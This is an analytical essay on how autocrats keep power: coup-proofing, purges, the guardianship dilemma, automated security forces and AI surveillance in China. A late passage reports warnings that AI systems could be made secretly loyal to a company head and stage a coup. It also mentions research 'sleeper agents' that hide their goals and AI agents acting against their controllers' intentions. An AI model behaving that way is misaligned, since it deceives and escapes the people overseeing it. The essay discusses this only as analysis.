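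However, Carrozza and colleagues compare kinds of regime, and the kind of regime only partly corresponds to how long its ruler has held power. An aspiring autocrat might be an elected president who starts dismantling democracy after eight years in office, while a new leader of an established autocracy inherits its police and cameras on the first day.

The packages also seem better suited to watching the public than to watching a ruler's allies, who are the main danger in the early years. Street cameras and automated censorship could make it harder to organise a demonstration, but they would do little to stop generals who already meet every week from planning a coup. AI would have to help prevent coups as well to make a large difference to a new ruler's chances of staying in power.

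## Does coup-proofing lengthen rule?

Insiders removed about two-thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's count of forced exits, so if rulers make themselves safer while in office, the effect should be clearest in coup-proofing, the measures they take against coups. The yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, and a measure can lower one while raising the other.

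### How rulers protect themselves

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, described how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guarded against their own armies. The main measures, most of which he covers, are:

- counterbalancing, or setting up armed forces outside the regular army, so that plotters have to defeat or win over a second force
- purges, which remove or demote officers who might lead a coup
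- promotion by loyalty or kinship, which fills the posts from which a coup could start with people who would probably fall with the ruler
- pay and equipment, which give officers less reason to rebel
- spying by several security agencies that watch the officers and one another, and report to the ruler separately

A ruler can recruit only a limited number of people through kinship. Syria's ruling family belonged to the Alawite religious minority, which made up about 12% of the population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. That is far more than the roughly two police officers per 1,000 people in the United States, but fewer than the 20 per 1,000 that Britain needed in Northern Ireland. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraqis, or one man of that age for every 7,000 people.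 He could give relatives the crucial commands, but he had to recruit nearly all his soldiers from outside the tribe.

Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* points out that money makes officers less willing to rebel but more capable of it. Researchers disagree about whether raising or cutting military spending counts as coup-proofing. Powell counts generous spending, while Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, counts cuts, because they deprive plotters of resources.

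Quinlivan compares periods over time as evidence that these measures work. By his count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad then took power and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote. So was Saddam Hussein, who had become president of Iraq in 1979. Both had survived military defeats.

But Quinlivan chose regimes that had lasted. The political scientist Erica De Bruin objects in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that studies of successful cases can't show whether coup-proofing or something else kept the ruler in office. Coups were also becoming less common across the leading Arab states by 1980. Quinlivan mentions possible reasons for this decline besides coup-proofing, including officers' loss of prestige after military defeats and the growing importance of civilian experts.

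### Whether rival forces stop coups

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing with a new dataset of security forces. The dataset records who supervised each force and where it was based, so she could identify the forces able to oppose the army in the capital. Her 2020 book extends the dataset to 110 countries over fifty years.

She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces, but no less likely to happen. Setting up a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because officers resented the competition.

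De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. Rival forces seemed to help mainly because their members had a reason to fight back. A new military government might disband or demote them. She found less evidence that dividing the forces kept plotters from coordinating. But all sixteen plots got as far as an attempt, so the sample leaves out any officers who gave up because, for example, they couldn't meet the commander of the presidential guard without arousing suspicion.

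An invented example shows how the two effects could combine. Suppose officers attempt a coup in 10% of years and half of their attempts succeed, so the ruler has a 5% risk of being overthrown each year. With a new guard, only a third of attempts succeed, but an attempt is twice as likely in the guard's first year. The ruler's risk is then 6.7% in that year and 3.3% in each later one. After two years, the ruler has about a 90% chance of still being in office, with or without the guard. After ten years, the chance is 69% with the guard and 60% without it. In this example, the guard lengthens rule on average, but the ruler first has to survive a year of higher risk.

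The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin found a higher risk of an attempt in the year after a ruler created a militia or intelligence service, but no significant effect from new presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies fit this pattern only partly. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and survived, while Modibo Keita of Mali built up a militia and fell to a coup. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana is an exception, because he created a presidential guard and also fell to a coup.

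De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out reverse causation. Rulers who expect a coup have good reason to create a new force, so the extra attempts might have happened anyway. The same problem could hide some of the benefits of counterbalancing. If the rulers most at risk are the most likely to adopt it, they may face more attempts than other rulers even if it deters some.

Other studies disagree with De Bruin and with each other. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) found that dividing the armed forces helps only up to a point. Jin combined sixteen indicators, including rival forces, purges and civilian control of ministries, into one score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005.

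| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Number of effective ground forces | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Paramilitary forces | Fewer | Attempts less likely to succeed |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Division into rival forces | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | Attempts less likely to succeed up to the same point, then more likely |
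| De Bruin | Forces able to oppose the army | No clear effect | Attempts less likely to succeed |
| De Bruin | Newly created forces | More in the next year | – |
| Jin | Combined score | Fewer | Fewer, but not once Jin controls for income and democracy |

A plausible reason for Böhmelt and Pilster's turning point is that two equal forces can block each other, but when there are four or five, two could combine against the rest.

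Jin and De Bruin measure different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they appear to. De Bruin measures how often coup attempts succeed, while Jin measures how often a successful coup happens in a given year, which also depends on the number of attempts. A country one point higher on Jin's scale, which runs from about -1.8 to 1.9, had 35% lower odds of an attempt. When Jin compared each country only with itself at other times, the odds were 44% lower.

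A high score does not always mean that a ruler is safe. Pakistan's civilian leaders score higher than its military rulers, partly because they kept officers out of the cabinet. Yet General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew one of these civilians, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1977, and General Pervez Musharraf overthrew another, Nawaz Sharif, in 1999.

Protection against one set of officers may also do little against another. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best defence depends on whether senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting. In Gabon, forces outside the regular army helped defeat a junior officer's coup against the president in January 2019. The commander of the presidential guard removed the same president in August 2023.

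Counterbalancing probably helps rulers survive the coups they face, but the evidence that it discourages attempts is weaker. None of these results shows that the protection grows with time. Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* comes closest to testing that, with data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. He found that coup-proofing ended the rapid sequences of coups in countries such as Syria, which gave rulers more time in power. But a ruler's risk of falling to a coup stayed roughly constant throughout a long tenure.

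This pattern is consistent with a level effect. It also counts against the view that rulers steadily make themselves safer, because the early removal of vulnerable rulers should by itself have lowered the average risk among those who remained. Svolik's worldwide figures, however, suggest that the risk of a coup falls substantially among long-serving rulers. Albrecht's result covers only one region, and too few rulers anywhere last long enough for a precise estimate of the risk in later years.

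### When rulers purge

Purging officers to prevent a coup can provoke one. In 1971, President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters took control of the country within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers therefore purge when officers are too weak to hit back, not when the danger of a coup is greatest. In her model, officers have a chance p₁ of carrying out a successful coup now and would normally have a chance p₂ later. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers tolerate it as long as waiting still leaves them at least as well placed as acting now:

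p₁ ≤ p₂/(1 + c).

Suppose a coup by the officers would have a 20% chance of success today, but they expect that chance to recover to 40%. The ruler can carry out a purge that halves their future chance, and they will put up with it. Their chance then stays at 20%, so their temporary weakness becomes a lasting one. If the officers are as strong today as they ever expect to be, any purge will provoke a coup.

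Svolik's model relies on rulers taking power in ways their allies can't clearly see. Sudduth points out that many rulers purge openly. Saddam announced the names of suspected officers and had them executed in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Allies may be unable to stop a ruler even when they can see what he is doing.

To test the model, Sudduth collected news reports of military purges under 438 autocrats in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in her data. She expected leaders to be unusually safe just after taking power in a coup, because the coup had shown everyone that enough armed men supported them. She expected this evidence of support to become less convincing over time.

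The results largely fit the theory. In their first three years, coup-installed leaders were less likely than other autocrats to fall to another coup. They were also more likely to purge officers, a difference that lasted about six years. The purge data exclude the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup, so revenge alone doesn't explain the pattern.

For leaders installed by a coup, the risk of another coup then rose. Selection can't explain a rising risk, so each leader's position probably became more dangerous. Their early purges did not prevent this, although the risk might have risen further without the purges. For other autocrats, the risk of a coup started high and later declined.

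Sudduth also found that rulers purged more often, and removed more senior officers, when the estimated risk of a coup was low by their country's standards. She estimated that risk partly from how the leader had taken power and how long ago, so the two results are not entirely independent. Still, both suggest that rulers often purge because they are already secure, at least for the moment. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) applies the same reasoning about timing to counterbalancing, and looks at what dictators do after a failed coup.

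Xi Jinping's purge of Zhang Youxia, one of China's most senior generals, is a recent example. An article in War on the Rocks calls Xi's specific motive unclear, but argues that it is risky to leave a respected and experienced general in a powerful post for a long time. If Sudduth is right, the purge is stronger evidence that Xi had little fear of the army's reaction than that a coup was close.

### Whether purges lengthen tenure

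McGovern tested the link between purges and tenure more directly, using cabinet changes to measure purges among the post-1990 autocrats who had lasted at least a year. On average, these autocrats replaced about 18% of the cabinet each year.

McGovern found that rulers who replaced more of their cabinet each year tended to stay in power longer. In a ruler's first four years, replacing 16% of the cabinet each year instead of 9% was associated with a 40% lower risk of losing office. She found no clear effect between years four and seven, and suggests this might be because term limits make many rulers vulnerable then. After year seven, the same difference in turnover was associated with a 47% lower risk.

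If purges gave rulers a compounding advantage, their effect should grow with time in office. The late estimate is slightly larger than the early one, but only 20 rulers lost office after year seven, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The results look more like an effect of constant size, with an unexplained gap in the middle years.

McGovern had expected early purges to be dangerous, but they appeared not to be. McGovern suggests that rulers may be good at judging when they can get away with one. This explanation is close to Sudduth's theory, and it weakens the case that purges cause long tenures. Rulers who purge only when their allies are weak would probably have lasted longer than others even without the purge.

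Cabinet turnover is also an uncertain measure of purges. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers often lump purges together with reshuffles, which may be routine or even reward the people who move. King Abdullah II of Jordan replaced about 54% of his cabinet each year, which probably reflects Jordan's frequent changes of government more than a continuous purge. Some of the longest-serving rulers in McGovern's data had turnover well below average, including Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea (6%) and Hun Sen of Cambodia (7%). Removing two dangerous generals could matter more than replacing a dozen ministers, but a count of cabinet changes doesn't measure the importance of each removal.

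### What coup-proofing costs

An officer chosen for loyalty may be a poor commander, and units that rarely train together will struggle to fight together. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue that coup-proofing makes armies perform worse in battle. De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* with showing the same. Quinlivan judged that Iraq and Syria had accepted serious limits on their military power to protect their leaders.

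This trade-off probably helps most rulers, because insiders remove far more rulers than foreign intervention does, and Saddam Hussein kept power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War. It hurts a ruler if a much stronger country decides to remove him, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

Rebellion at home is a more common danger. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) describes a dilemma that Philip Roessler identified in Africa. Giving a rival ethnic group posts in the government makes it less likely to rebel, but its members can use those posts to stage a coup. African groups with positions in central government attempt and succeed at coups more often than groups without them. In Chad, a 1979 peace agreement gave one of the warring leaders the defence ministry, and he used his troops to seize power in 1982.

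A ruler who excludes rivals to prevent a coup may face a civil war instead. The Assad family ruled Syria for 54 years without losing power to a coup, but rebels drove Bashar al-Assad out in December 2024.

The forces that guard against coups can make rebellions harder to fight. Powell (2017) argues that the main problem arises when a ruler fears a coup too much to send these forces away from the capital. De Bruin found that a failed or contested coup was more likely to become a civil war if rival armed forces existed. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 led to civil war.

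Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging a powerful general can discourage unrest, because it shows other opponents that the regime can identify its enemies and act against them. A secure ruler could benefit, but a failed purge would reveal weakness.

### What AI monitoring of officers would change

Officers have always had to hide their plots from the ruler's spies. AI could search far more of their messages, movements and bank records than human agents can. It could also look for patterns that no single report would reveal, such as two commanders who stop phoning each other but keep visiting the same town.

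The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that Chinese authorities had tested something similar on civilian officials, an AI system called Zero Trust that compared government databases to find signs of corruption. It had identified thousands of officials, but several local governments had stopped using it. AI can therefore help a government check its own staff, but the staff may be able to get rid of it. Finding an unexplained payment is also much easier than detecting an intention to overthrow the president, and there is little public evidence on whether any ruler has used AI to stop a coup. The rest of the argument is conjecture based on what political scientists know about older methods.

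Suppose first that only the ruler sees more. In the earlier example, the allies attempted a coup only if its chance of success was above 75%. If an undetected plot would succeed 90% of the time, monitoring that uncovered just one plot in six would lower the chance to 75% and deter them. The ruler wouldn't need an especially accurate system, as long as the plotters believed it worked.

Better warning of a coup would help insecure rulers most, because a ruler whose allies are already too weak to act gains little from it. An insecure ruler could use the protection to take posts from allies while they were afraid to respond, and give those posts to loyalists. The loyalists would still hold them if officers later learned to evade the monitoring. Monitoring that at first had a level effect could then produce a slope effect.

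De Bruin's findings give two reasons to doubt that monitoring software would reliably protect rulers from coups. First, coup attempts increased after rulers created new intelligence services, the closest historical equivalent. Officers who learn that the ruler will soon be able to monitor them have a reason to act before then. Software might provoke them less than a new secret police force would, since an existing agency could install it secretly, but it can't deter officers who don't know about it. Second, her case studies suggest that rival forces defeat coups mainly by fighting back, which monitoring can't do.

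Sudduth's model suggests a different danger for officers. If monitoring reduced their chances by the same proportion this year and every year afterwards, they would have no more reason than before to tolerate a purge, because waiting would not improve their position. But if they expected to find ways around the system within a year or two, they would be temporarily weak while it was new. That would be the ruler's best time to purge them. (Her model leaves out the punishment of failed plotters, which could deter them even if the monitoring never became less effective.)

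If allies could also see more of what the ruler was doing, small power grabs would be harder to pass off as routine decisions. Suppose one in five suspicious appointments is a real power grab. If an AI system flagged 80% of the real grabs and 20% of the other appointments, a flagged appointment would have a 50% chance of being a real grab, up from 20% without the system. Allies could object earlier, while they still held enough posts to make a credible threat, and a ruler who expected this might not attempt a grab.

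Better information would help the ruler's allies only if they could act on it together, and the ruler's surveillance system might be designed to detect those discussions. Sudduth's examples also show that better information doesn't help allies who are too weak to resist.

The ruler will usually have better access to data. A president can order the security services to hand over a general's phone records, but a general can't normally demand the president's. Access might be more equal where members of a party committee jointly control the monitoring and can see the results, since they could then use the records to check the leader.

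Someone also has to run the system, and that person would know which officers were disloyal and could warn the ruler, blackmail the officers or join them. Rulers have traditionally dealt with this danger by having several agencies spy on one another, as Quinlivan describes. AI might let a ruler do the same with fewer people, but that would concentrate power in whoever maintained the software and chose what the ruler saw.

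## Could automated forces remove a ruler's dependence on soldiers?

A ruler who could detect every plot would still need soldiers, who can refuse an order or take power themselves. Davidson and Amodei argue that machines could one day do the soldiers' work. How much safer this would make a ruler depends on which parts of that work the machines take over and who controls them.

### The guardianship dilemma

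Any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. When Milton Obote seized the presidency of Uganda in 1966, he sent troops under Idi Amin to storm the palace of the king of Buganda, whom he had displaced as president. In 1971, Amin overthrew Obote, whom he had earlier protected.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know a strong army may cause them trouble later. In their model, a ruler can keep soldiers loyal by paying them enough. But when conflict over public spending is serious, the ruler can't credibly promise to keep paying a full-sized army enough to stay loyal. The ruler therefore keeps the army small, which prevents a coup but leaves the state weaker. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that coups never happen in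 this model, so it can't explain why they happen in practice.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that can prevent democracy only with an army. The elite can allow democracy, repress the public with soldiers it pays well enough to keep loyal, or repress the public with lower-paid soldiers and risk a coup. Sometimes the third option is best for the elite, so coups do happen in the model. Oil and other natural resources have mixed effects, because they give the elite more money to pay soldiers but also give soldiers more to gain from taking over.

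Some rulers have eased the dilemma by sharing power. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this is why regimes founded by rebels tend to last long. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win the war, and after years of fighting together each side has good reason to believe the other's promises.

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks the enemy. A general who overthrows the ruler must then deal with whatever threat the army was meant to meet, so a serious threat can keep the general loyal. In their model, the army's strength s is its resources multiplied by the general's competence, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). The army then faces a threat of strength T from outside the government, either foreign or domestic, and defeats it with probability s/(s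 + T). The general stays loyal if

b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) - c,

where b is the value of the general's present position, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country), and c is the cost of attempting a coup.

The table uses invented values: b is 0.4, c is 0.1, and the army is three times as strong as the ruler's guards. The last column gives the strongest army that would stay loyal at each level of threat.

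| Outside threat (T) | General's expected payoff from loyalty | General's expected payoff from a coup attempt | Choice | Strongest army that stays loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Coup | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.35 | Coup | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Coup | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | Loyalty | 3.6 |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can choose an army from the last column and never face a coup, although that army may be too weak to defeat the enemy. This no longer works when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 10 and the real threat is 2, the general has an army of 3.6 and will stage a coup. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 2 and the real threat is 10, the army stays loyal but has only a 14% chance of winning, compared with 26% for the larger army.

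### When soldiers refuse

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that disloyal soldiers can bring down a ruler by failing to stop an uprising as well as by staging a coup. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that they were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. A comparison of the 2011 Arab uprisings by the political scientist Zoltan Barany gives an idea of how often members of the security forces do so once protests become very large.

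| Country | What the army did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Refused to save the president | Fled after four weeks |
| Egypt | Refused to save the president | Resigned after 18 days |
| Libya | Split | Died in a civil war, after foreign air strikes |
| Yemen | Split | Left office after about a year |
| Bahrain | Stayed loyal | Survived, with help from Saudi-led troops |
| Syria | Mostly stayed loyal | Survived until December 2024 |

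The six cases all come from one region and involved unusually serious protests. Soldiers also try to guess who will win, so an army may abandon a ruler partly because the ruler is already losing. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much a loyal army would have helped in Tunisia or Egypt.

In Romania in 1989, soldiers obeyed at first, firing on protesters in the city of Timișoara on 17 December. Five days later, after his defence minister died suddenly, Ceaușescu put General Victor Stănculescu in charge. Stănculescu ordered the troops in Bucharest back to their barracks and persuaded Ceaușescu to leave by helicopter.

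An army of obedient machines would have kept following orders as the crowds grew. It might well have followed the order to return to barracks too, because that order came from the minister Ceaușescu had just put in command. Automation would have saved Ceaușescu only if the machines had been built to take such orders from him alone, or if he had chosen a different minister.

### What automation would change

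Automation would make the biggest difference to repression. Soldiers may refuse to act against a crowd because they have relatives in it or fear being tried under the next government, and neither reason applies to a machine. The machines wouldn't have to be fully autonomous, because a ruler who needs only a few operators can choose them carefully.

Quinlivan described the limits of recruiting by kinship. Saddam Hussein's tribe could provide about one man of military age for every 7,000 Iraqis. In a country of 20 million, the same ratio would provide about 2,900 men. Ordinary policing at American levels would take about 40,000 officers, and policing at the level Britain needed in Northern Ireland would take about 400,000. If one machine could replace one officer, the ruler's relatives could operate the whole force by each controlling about 14 machines in normal times, or about 140 during an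 insurgency.

The effect on coups is harder to predict. Machines without ambitions wouldn't plot, but their operators might. McMahon and Slantchev mention that a very large and complex army might be harder to organise for a coup, which could help explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea have stayed out of power, though they think such cases are exceptional. Automation would make a coup easier to organise because the plotters would need fewer accomplices. If each commander has a 90% chance of joining and keeping the secret, a plot that needs ten commanders has about a 35% chance of getting started, compared with 81% for a plot that needs only two.

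A fairly small increase in the risk of a coup could cancel out the benefit of obedient automated riot police. In Svolik's count of forced exits, coups accounted for 68%, and popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise together accounted for about 20%. If machines eliminated uprisings and public pressure, but their operators posed a 30% higher risk of a coup than the generals they replaced, the ruler's total risk would be about the same as before.

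A ruler who trusted automated forces could also build an army as strong as foreign threats required, instead of stopping at the strongest one that would stay loyal. Gunitsky expects a second benefit, because dictators have usually chosen loyal mediocrities over capable people who might turn on them, and machines could be both loyal and capable. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers need to sacrifice competence for loyalty. They argue that a ruler does better to appoint the most competent general available and limit the army's resources, because resources cost money and competence doesn't. They may underestimate the danger of competent generals, since a ruler can withhold ammunition but can't easily take away a general's reputation among the troops.

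AI could help a ruler assess foreign threats even if the soldiers were still human. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat gets closer to the general's. If the ruler had an independent AI analysis of satellite images, a general who exaggerated the danger would be less likely to persuade the ruler to build too strong an army. The analysis would help less if it relied on the army's own reports.

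The transition to an automated army could be dangerous for a ruler, because soldiers might stage a coup before machines replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues identify a similar problem in new democracies. A democracy that inherits a powerful army will want to reform it at the first opportunity, so soldiers don't believe promises of future pay and may stage a coup while they still can. McMahon and Slantchev reply that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should keep wages high. But soldiers facing replacement by machines would soon be unable to threaten a coup, so they couldn't count on those wages. In a regime founded by rebels, replacing the commanders would also break the bargain that had kept the regime stable.

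Acemoglu and colleagues found that a democracy's promises to its soldiers are more credible when the country needs them for national defence. A cautious autocrat might apply the same logic by automating the riot police first and keeping human soldiers to defend the borders. The army would then have less reason to fear for its future, but it could still stage a coup.

### The last mile

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian predicts that the costs to autocrats will rise in unexpected ways.

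Surveillance could add to the enforcers' work. In the earlier example, a 99% accurate system scanned a million people and flagged about 10,000. At American levels of policing, a population of a million has about 2,000 officers, so each officer would have to make five arrests to detain everyone on the list. A ruler could instead investigate most of those people quietly, but someone would still have to detain the real opponents.

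Enforcers can also use their position to make demands. *Preventive Repression*, by Dragu and Przeworski, models the relationship between a ruler and the security agencies that stop opponents from organising. One problem it identifies is that these agencies can use political influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler. Security chiefs can therefore reduce what a ruler gains from power even if they never disobey an order or plan a coup.

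One reply to Lian is that the problem lasts only as long as the enforcers are human. Governments can already enforce some decisions without sending anyone to a person's door. Officials in Henan restricted bank depositors' movements by turning their health codes red instead of arresting them. A government can also freeze a bank account or cut off a phone. These measures work well against people who want to get on with their lives, but much less well against a crowd that has already decided to break the rules. A red code also works only if a guard at the station is willing to turn the person away.

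Rulers can also use AI to monitor their enforcers. A police officer who falsely reports that a dissident wasn't at home may be easier to catch if cameras recorded the dissident going in. This should reduce quiet shirking, but it would do little against open refusal. Ceaușescu knew that his army had stopped fighting, but he had nobody to send against it.

Lian's argument therefore seems right for now and for as long as police work requires people, but that requirement isn't a permanent limit on autocrats. If machines took over that work, the power to refuse would move to whoever could stop the machines.

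### Who could still refuse

The people operating the machines would be the most direct replacement for soldiers, and they could refuse orders in much the same way. There would be fewer of them, and they would often work far from the people they were acting against. Protesters could no longer win over conscripts by talking to them, so a ruler would probably face fewer refusals, but each one would take away more of the force. If 50 of 5,000 soldiers go home, the ruler loses 1% of the force. If one of 50 operators goes home, and each controls 100 machines, the ruler loses 2% until someone else takes over.

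Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier are more worried about the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guards, who came to decide who ruled. The work is too technical for a ruler to check, so engineers could change which threats the system flags without anyone in the palace noticing. They could also help a challenger with little effort, by delaying alerts for a few hours or letting a camera network fail while a rebel column headed for the capital, as Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries did in Russia in 2023.

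This is the second kind of disloyalty that Paine describes, and it may especially tempt engineers. A new ruler would need people who could run the machines. So unlike a secret policeman who had tortured the new ruler's supporters, the engineers could expect to keep their jobs, as competent officers often do.

Gunitsky points to Russia as evidence that governments already know how hard engineers are to replace. When IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It excused IT workers again when it mobilised reservists seven months later. This is good evidence that the engineers had bargaining power, but weaker evidence that they could threaten the president, since most of them presumably had ordinary jobs in the wider economy.

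A ruler might try to reduce the danger by paying the engineers extremely well, which automation would make affordable. A budget that pays 100,000 soldiers $10,000 each could pay 1,000 engineers and operators $1 million each. But the state they could seize would be just as valuable as before, and each would get a larger share of it because there would be fewer of them. This resembles the mixed effect that Acemoglu and colleagues expect from natural resources.

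Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so some of the people they depend on will be foreigners. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky notes that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the huge data centre in Abu Dhabi that is central to the country's AI plans.

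Rulers have often wanted foreign guards, who have no local following and fewer ties to protesters. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to create a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign AI supplier offers the same advantages. Unlike a hired battalion, though, it may be able to shut off its services remotely, and its own government may order it to.

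From 12 to 30 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone (Schneier 2026, *Essays*). As far as is known, nobody was using these models to hold down a population, but 18 days would be a very long time for a ruler to lose access during an uprising. Ceaușescu fled five days after his soldiers fired on the protesters in Timișoara.

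The US government has treated a supplier's influence as a danger. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The month before, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

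The appeals court's ruling suggests that governments will take seriously the possibility that a supplier could disable an army in the field, and will try to avoid suppliers who set conditions. It doesn't establish that a supplier could do this. An autocrat could avoid such suppliers by downloading an open model and running it on computers in their own country, where no foreign company could switch it off. The ruler would still need replacement chips, spare parts for the robots and people to repair both, but shortages of these would usually take months to have an effect. A ruler who had stocked up could survive a short crisis without the supplier's help.

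Owning the computers wouldn't guarantee the AI's loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought warn that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually into military systems that staged a coup. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. Anyone who bought such a system would face an extreme form of the guardianship dilemma, because a whole army could change sides at once.

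The AI might also fail to follow orders without anyone having planned it. Schneier describes how AI agents have repeatedly completed tasks in ways that went against their controllers' intentions. A mistake of this kind could make a machine fail to fire or fire on the wrong people.

### How far robots have got

By late 2026, no government had shown that it could put down a mass protest without relying on people. China has some of the most ambitious plans to automate this work. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the present system as corrupt, costly and labor-intensive. He reports that the Communist Party wants a system that needs little human participation, in which AI operates drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

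So far, AI has advanced further in police command centres than on the street. The Spanish version of Weber's article, *El estado de vigilancia impulsado por la IA de China* (2026), compares Chinese city police to drone pilots, because more and more of them sit at screens showing data filtered by AI. Officers used that data to direct units on the ground, but language models are taking over this work too. Weber also predicts that robots will go from supporting the police to detaining dissidents themselves.

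If automation continues in this order, it will replace dispatchers and middle-ranking commanders before it replaces the officers who make arrests. That could still help a ruler, because a local commander who sympathises with protesters can send the police to the wrong street, and a language model under central control would be less likely to do so. But the officers on the street could refuse orders, so the last-mile problem would remain.

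Machines have done more in war. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. People controlled the machines remotely. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen, which helps when the enemy jams the radio signal.

Much of this doesn't transfer to policing. A drone can destroy a vehicle in a field, but police have to search flats, separate organisers from bystanders, take people away alive and guard them afterwards. Police have used drones against crowds, but mostly to watch them or to drop tear gas. When police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in February 2024, the farmers flew kites to bring the drones down.

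Killing is easier to automate than arresting. A ruler with armed drones and a few hundred loyal operators could probably fire on a crowd today, even if the army refused to. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 through extreme violence, so a ruler who could rely on drone operators to do the same would have an important advantage. But unless the army stood aside, the operators would then have to defend the ruler against it.

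## Does AI surveillance prevent revolts?

If a ruler can prevent a protest, he doesn't have to order anyone to fire on it. AI surveillance might prevent protests by helping the police find organisers early, or by frightening people into staying at home. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from China, where researchers can compare hundreds of local governments that bought the technology at different times.

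### Facial recognition and local unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on cause and effect. It combines news reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures (the level of government between province and county) from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. Unrest here includes protests, public demands such as calls for a change of leader, and threats such as calls for a boycott. The paper identifies 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, and about 28,000 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, mainly the police. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

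Local governments bought more police AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had grown only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

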